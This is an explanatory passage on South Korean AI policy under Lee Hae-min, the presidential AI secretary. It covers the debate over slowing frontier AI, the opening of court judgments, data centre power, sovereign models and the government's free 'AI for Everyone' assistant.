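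Lee promised to listen to industry and labour during the Assembly's debate and to balance companies' use of AI against people's jobs and incomes. On the day Lee was nominated as Senior Secretary for AI, Lee said that people must not drop out in the AI transition and that every decision should put them at the centre. Edaily's *이해민 AI수석 “AI 전환서 사람이 탈락하면 안돼”…‘AI 기본사회법’ 탄력* (2026) described the appointment as a boost for the bill.

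That may prove right, since Lee can now argue for the levy inside the government, which can submit its own bill. In the Assembly, though, there is no sign that a committee has voted on the levy, and the two companion bills also need the finance committee's approval. Lee Ju-hee is still in the Assembly and filing technology bills. One, from 23 November 2026, would require AI glasses to show when they are recording and wearers to tell the people they film, with penalties of up to 10 million won, Edaily reported. It would protect people affected by a device they do not use, much as Lee Hae-min wanted the AI Basic Act to do.

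### The debate over slowing down

Levies and labels do not address the risk that developers will be unable to control an AI system. Such fears concern frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time, and AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. Other lawmakers proposed rules for both in the summer of 2026. Kim Hyun's bill of 25 June would require businesses to decide in advance what an agent may do and to manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. For example, an agent that books business trips might be allowed to read a calendar but not to send money. Chae Hyun-il's bill would require public bodies to carry out a security review before using AI and to control which systems it can enter.

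On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, called for developers of frontier models to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk broadly agreed. Four days later the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied in a social media post, which 안 reported. Bae accepted that AI brings risks that are hard to predict but argued that South Korea could not slow down, because a leading country loses little by doing so, whereas one that is catching up risks falling behind in its economy and security as well as in AI. Bae called for "speed responsibility", which meant accelerating research and industrial use while building brakes that work.

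The National AI Strategy Committee held a seminar on the question on 1 October. Ha Jung-woo, its vice-chair, conceded that the risks had grown but said safe frontier AI was essential for South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. The committee planned to develop the country's own models while speeding up verification and control even more, according to 박종진 of the Electronic Times. Bae and Ha work closely with Lee, but their statements do not show what Lee thinks.

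Their argument is strong against a slowdown by South Korea alone. The most capable models come from elsewhere, so a slowdown would set the country back and barely reduce the danger. It is a much weaker objection to Amodei's proposal, which was mainly about the leading companies. South Korea could support limits on those companies and still try to catch up. It could also offer to accept the same limits once its own models reach that level, and Bae's post does not rule out either option.

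Kim Sung-hoon, head of the Korean AI company Upstage, went further at the seminar. Kim expected AI that improves itself and said South Korea should build it before considering a slowdown, because slowing down earlier would leave the country dependent on foreign companies. The worry about dependence is reasonable, but building first is dangerous. People are most likely to lose control of AI once it can improve itself, so safeguards added after that may be too late.

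Others at the seminar questioned whether the country had the brakes Bae described. Choi Dae-seon, who runs an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said the law's present categories could not adequately manage frontier models, 서효빈 of iNews24 reported. One category, high-impact AI, depends on the field in which a system is used, but a frontier model can be used in almost any field. The other covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold set by the decree. A developer can stay below that threshold and still produce a very capable system through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's answers.

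Lee Han-ul, vice-president of the AI security company AIM Intelligence, wanted South Korea to be able to test and control models independently while working with other countries. The country has had an AI Safety Institute since November 2024. But testing only restrains developers if someone can act on a bad result, and during the AI Basic Act's grace period, a developer that ignored an order from the science ministry would be unlikely to face even a fine.

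## Public data, computing and national AI strategy

Lee Hae-min has argued since at least 2024 that South Korea needs machine-readable data, electricity, data centres and companies that build products, as well as good models, to compete in AI. Lee's bills in this area therefore cover subjects from court judgments to computing infrastructure. As Senior Secretary for AI, Lee now has to get ministries to share the data needed for "AI for Everyone", the government's free AI assistant, which is due to launch on 15 December 2026.

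### Opening court judgments

In November 2024, Lee told reporters asking about the AI Basic Act that the most important step the government could take to promote the industry was to release public data in machine-readable form, Asia Business Daily reported. People can easily read a scanned document, but software has to convert the image into text first and makes mistakes doing so. Lee wanted companies to train AI on accurate, well-organised public documents, and gave this as the reason for proposing a Judgment Disclosure Act.

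South Korean courts publish far less than those in many other democracies. They release Supreme Court precedents and a selection of lower-court rulings. Since 2023 they have also put civil, administrative and patent judgments online before these become final, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Towards Full Disclosure of Judgments* (2024). Each costs 1,000 won (about 67 cents) to read.

A tenant whose landlord refuses to return a deposit may want to know how courts have treated similar landlords, but without paying, the tenant can read only about the first 1,000 characters of each judgment. Lee Jeonghyun, a judge, told a court research conference in May 2026 that nobody could tell from such a preview whether a judgment was useful. *Judicial Policy Institute Proposes Abolishing Judgment Viewing Fees* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that the judge proposed abolishing the fee, replacing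 it with a monthly subscription, or charging only people who view more than 100 judgments a month. A free allowance of 100 would be plenty for the tenant, but a company that wanted to train a model on a million judgments would still owe about a billion won ($670,000).

The courts also remove the names of people and companies from judgments. Lee Jeonghyun wanted company names restored, because data protection law does not treat them as personal information and removing them makes judgments less useful as data. Restoring them would also help the tenant if the landlord were a company with a history of keeping deposits. Kim Jaenam, another judge, replied that a company's name can immediately reveal who runs it, which is why the courts have hidden company names since 2019. That is a good reason to hide the name of a one-person business but a weak one in the case of a large corporation.

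Kim Jaenam also worried that free access would let people with bad intentions collect judgments in bulk, and that AI analysis of the judgments could encourage litigants to pick the court most likely to favour them. The second problem has a narrower remedy than keeping judgments closed. France publishes judgments but in 2019 made it a crime to use judges' names to analyse or predict how they decide.

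The Korean Bar Association wants lawyers to get access to judgments first. One of its officials said that personal information would leak even from anonymised judgments, and that commercial use could leave the legal market to "the logic of capital", according to 비즈한국's *Judgments are Money*. The privacy concern is serious, since a judgment can describe a family or an illness in enough detail for neighbours to recognise the people in it. But lawyers can already buy anonymised lower-court judgments from companies such as LBox for tens of thousands of won a month, so giving them priority would mostly preserve an advantage they have over the tenant. The association and Lee disagree about commercial use, because Lee wants start-ups to build businesses on this data.

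President Lee Jae-myung also promised wider disclosure during his campaign, as The Asia Business Daily's *Is Full Public Disclosure of Court Rulings on the Horizon?* noted. In December 2025 the Assembly amended the Criminal Procedure Act to open lower-court criminal judgments before they become final. It is unclear whether the amendment drew on Lee Hae-min's bill.

Courts still sometimes refuse to release judgments. The Seoul Central District Court refused to release its judgment on former president Yoon Suk-yeol's insurrection charge, and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy sued. The group won in September 2026, according to 이데일리's *참여연대, '윤석열 내란 1심 판결문 비공개' 취소 소송 승소* (2026).

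### Software that does legal work

In July 2025 Lee filed two bills to make use of court judgments. The first would have the government draw up plans to promote legal technology, open public data, train specialists and help start-ups, including with expansion abroad. The Asia Business Daily's *"Let's Boost Legal Services with AI"* (2025) explains that Korean companies struggle to offer services such as predicting lawsuit outcomes or automatically drafting documents because the law gives them no clear basis.

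The tenant might also pay a website to draft a claim against the landlord. The Attorney-at-Law Act punishes people who are not lawyers for doing legal work for money, but it is unclear when selling drafting software counts as legal work. The bar association takes a strict view. It disciplined 123 lawyers for using LawTalk, a site that connects lawyers with clients, but the justice ministry cancelled the penalties in September 2023.

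Start-ups need to know what legal drafting software may do without a lawyer, and a tenant who uses it needs to know who pays if the draft is wrong. The measures The Asia Business Daily describes mainly support the industry. Money and data would help a start-up build the software, but the company would still risk prosecution for selling it. Lee said the bills should also protect people who use legal services. A rule on liability for bad drafts would protect them more than a promotion plan would.

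The companion bill would amend the Court Organization Act to open the courts' AI tools to everyone. One of these came with the electronic litigation system that the courts launched in January 2025. A user enters a case number and receives a list of similar cases. The bill would give the tenant the same list that a judge can see, which would be fairer to someone without a lawyer. But the tenant has no case number until the lawsuit begins, and the list would be most useful before deciding whether to sue.

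On 9 June 2026 the National Court Administration said it would build a public search system that finds judgments from questions in everyday language, Edaily reported. This would be closer to what the tenant needs and would meet much of the bill's purpose without a new law, though a statute would stop the courts from withdrawing the service later. No committee vote has been reported on either of Lee's July 2025 bills, which have now lost their sponsor.

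### Data centres and electricity

Lee's January 2026 bill described AI data centres as strategic assets on which the country's industrial competitiveness and security depend. 김 reports that the bill aimed to give the state a legal basis for supporting large ones. The merged AI Data Centre Act kept the goal of promoting them. 김 does not trace any article of the Act to Lee, or mention any rule on permits or power supply that the committee kept or dropped from Lee's text, so Lee's documented contribution is the case for a special law.

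The rules on permits and power will largely determine whether that law works, because a company can have land, money and chips and still wait years for electricity. Since June 2024, anyone planning to draw 10 megawatts or more in an area where the grid is under strain has had to submit an assessment of the effect on the grid. The state power company, KEPCO, can also refuse a large new customer if supplying it would endanger other users. Exempting data centres from such checks would speed up construction but would not add transmission capacity.

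In November 2024 Lee said that companies able to run large data centres should receive electricity that meets the RE100 standard, and that the government should use public support to make this possible. RE100 is an international initiative whose members commit to using only renewable electricity. Many members press their suppliers to do the same, so the standard matters to Korean exporters even though no law requires it.

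A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. Solar panels in South Korea produce about 15% of their maximum output on average, so matching that total would take roughly 670 megawatts of panels. On a bright day they could produce more than six times what the centre needs, but nothing at night. RE100 members generally match their consumption with renewable power over a year, so the centre could meet the standard while running on gas, coal and nuclear power every night.

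Lee's proposal would therefore cut emissions but do little to relieve the grid. It could also be unfair. Renewables supply only about a tenth of the country's electricity, so if the state helped data centres buy renewable power, other manufacturers would have less to buy. The companies Lee named are big enough to run data centres and are among those best able to pay for the power themselves. Public money is easier to justify for new wind farms and power lines, which other users could share.

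Building data centres in better locations would help more. Most are in or near Seoul, while much of the country's solar and wind power comes from the south-west. Residents around the capital have fought planned centres over noise, electromagnetic fields and high-voltage cables under their streets. The government plans to put its national AI computing centre in Haenam, on the south-western coast, which is close to renewable power and far from most objectors, but also far from most of the engineers and customers.

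Ahn Cheol-soo, a People Power Party lawmaker, puts more hope in small modular reactors, compact nuclear plants that could supply a data centre at night. But nuclear power does not count towards RE100, and South Korea does not plan to have its first such reactor running until the mid-2030s, so these reactors cannot meet the demand Lee described.

### Sovereign AI and open models

Sovereign AI means models and computing capacity that a country develops or controls itself. The government has made it a priority, and AI for Everyone will run on domestic models, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). Lee's record on the subject is more limited than the job might suggest. In April 2026 Lee held a forum at the Assembly on building an open AI ecosystem, which 김 describes as a discussion of how to make the domestic industry more competitive.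 Open models are those anyone can download and adapt.

Lee's clearest intervention on public computing came at the 2025 audit, when Lee asked how the government would monitor spending on its AI programme. Asking this was sensible because the programme buys chips in bulk, chips lose value quickly, and a half-empty computing centre wastes most of what it cost. The question does not show how much computing Lee thought the state should buy.

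In a July interview with The Asia Business Daily (2026), Ahn said South Korea lacked the talent and capital to compete with the United States and China in general-purpose models. In Ahn's view, it should keep core AI skills but use open and foreign models to build products for manufacturing, healthcare and robots. Ahn also wanted to train AI on the country's historical records, and pointed out that a translation of the Joseon dynasty's annals had led to successful films and television dramas.

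Ahn, who wrote the V3 antivirus program, argued mainly from history that a country can do well by building software on foundations it does not own. South Korea never developed its own DOS or Windows, yet Korean companies built V3, the Hangul word processor and the web portals Naver and Daum on top of them.

Foreign AI models differ from Windows in how much control the supplier keeps. A purchased copy of Windows kept working, but a company that uses a foreign model over the internet depends on the supplier every day. ZDNet Korea reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would stop supplying its models to the coding tool Cursor when their contract ended in November. A Korean hospital that lost access to a model in this way would have to replace it in its diagnostic software and test everything again.

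Open models largely remove this danger, because a hospital that has downloaded one can keep running it. But they do not guarantee access to the next version, and the country still needs people who can check and repair them. An attractive middle course would therefore be for South Korea to adapt open models for most products and train its own where losing access would do serious harm, as in defence or public administration.

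Lee and Ahn could probably both accept that. Lee stressed data, power and software, which implies that a model alone is not enough, and Ahn's plan to train AI on Korean records needs the kind of public data that Lee wanted to release. They differ more clearly over how the law should treat companies. Ahn wanted the law to put more weight on promotion and wanted the Assembly to revise the AI Basic Act at least once a year, while Lee defended the Act as a flexible framework whose core would need fewer changes. Yearly revision would keep the law up to date with the technology, but companies would have less time to learn each version of the rules.

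Ahn also objected to having a presidential secretary for AI alone, and proposed a science and technology chief with secretaries for AI, quantum computing and small reactors. Lee's office already covers research and energy as well as AI, so the dispute is partly about the office's name and partly about which fields get its attention. Ahn has a point about the second, because Lee's first months in the post have focused mainly on AI services.

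### The CAIO council and the draft legal framework

Most of the agenda at Lee's first CAIO council, on 2 October 2026, concerned problems that no ministry could solve alone. The science ministry asked other agencies to open data and software connections for AI for Everyone. The interior ministry presented work on a government-wide data pipeline and asked for cooperation, while the privacy regulator raised the protection of personal data in public bodies, according to 김 and 박.

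These requests conflict. An official who shares a database with the assistant gains little if the assistant works well and may be blamed if the data leak. Lee wants the council to settle such conflicts and plans to let ministries propose joint projects there. The council's expansion from 28 to 42 agencies was decided, but neither account reports that the meeting settled the requests for data.

The National AI Strategy Committee also presented a draft framework for AI legislation, meant to give ministries the common direction that Ha Jung-woo promised them again in November. The framework can influence government bills in practice because the Ministry of Government Legislation now sits on the council, but it has much less influence over bills that lawmakers write themselves. All of Lee's own AI bills were lawmakers' bills, so Lee should know how easily the Assembly could ignore the framework.

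### AI for Everyone

The planned assistant is the first large test of Lee's work as coordinator. Explaining the rules for a childcare payment to a parent requires only current public information. Checking whether that parent qualifies requires records of income and family members, which different agencies hold. Applying on the parent's behalf requires sending a form to a government system and receiving an answer. Each step is more useful than the one before, but errors also do more damage.

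On 6 November the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the Strategy Committee that the government would connect public and private services to the assistant so that it could do more than answer questions, 김 reported. This was in line with what Lee had wanted, but Bae's ministry runs the project. The service was already in preparation when Lee took office, so Lee should not be credited with it.

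Three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, have built separate versions. SK Telecom's works through phone calls and text messages and Kakao's through the messaging app KakaoTalk, while KT's draws on property and shopping information and on television, as 김 reported in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (2026). This should help people who would never install a chatbot, such as a grandmother who is comfortable making phone calls.

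It also places private companies between citizens and the state. In November, Financial News called for clear rules on access to public data and a way for users to see which permissions they have given the assistant and which information it has used. The parent could then notice if a tool with permission to check one benefit had also looked at medical records. The concern is reasonable, since in 2025 hackers stole SIM card data on about 23 million SK Telecom subscribers, and the privacy regulator fined the company a record 134.8 billion won.

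Bae gave the launch date at a cabinet meeting on 1 December. The government promises a free service that performs nearly as well as paid foreign ones, and 송 (2026), in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*, put its performance at 90% of a paid version's. This average is hard to interpret without knowing the tests, because a wrong answer about the childcare payment could cost the parent months of income, while a slightly worse restaurant recommendation would do no harm.

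The government is also considering vouchers and a "data dividend" to attract users and make the companies compete, according to 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026). A data dividend usually means paying people for the use of their data. President Lee tried one in 2020 as governor of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, and users of local payment cards received roughly 100 won each. A payment that small would not persuade many people to switch assistants. As of early December, the vouchers and the dividend were both still under review.
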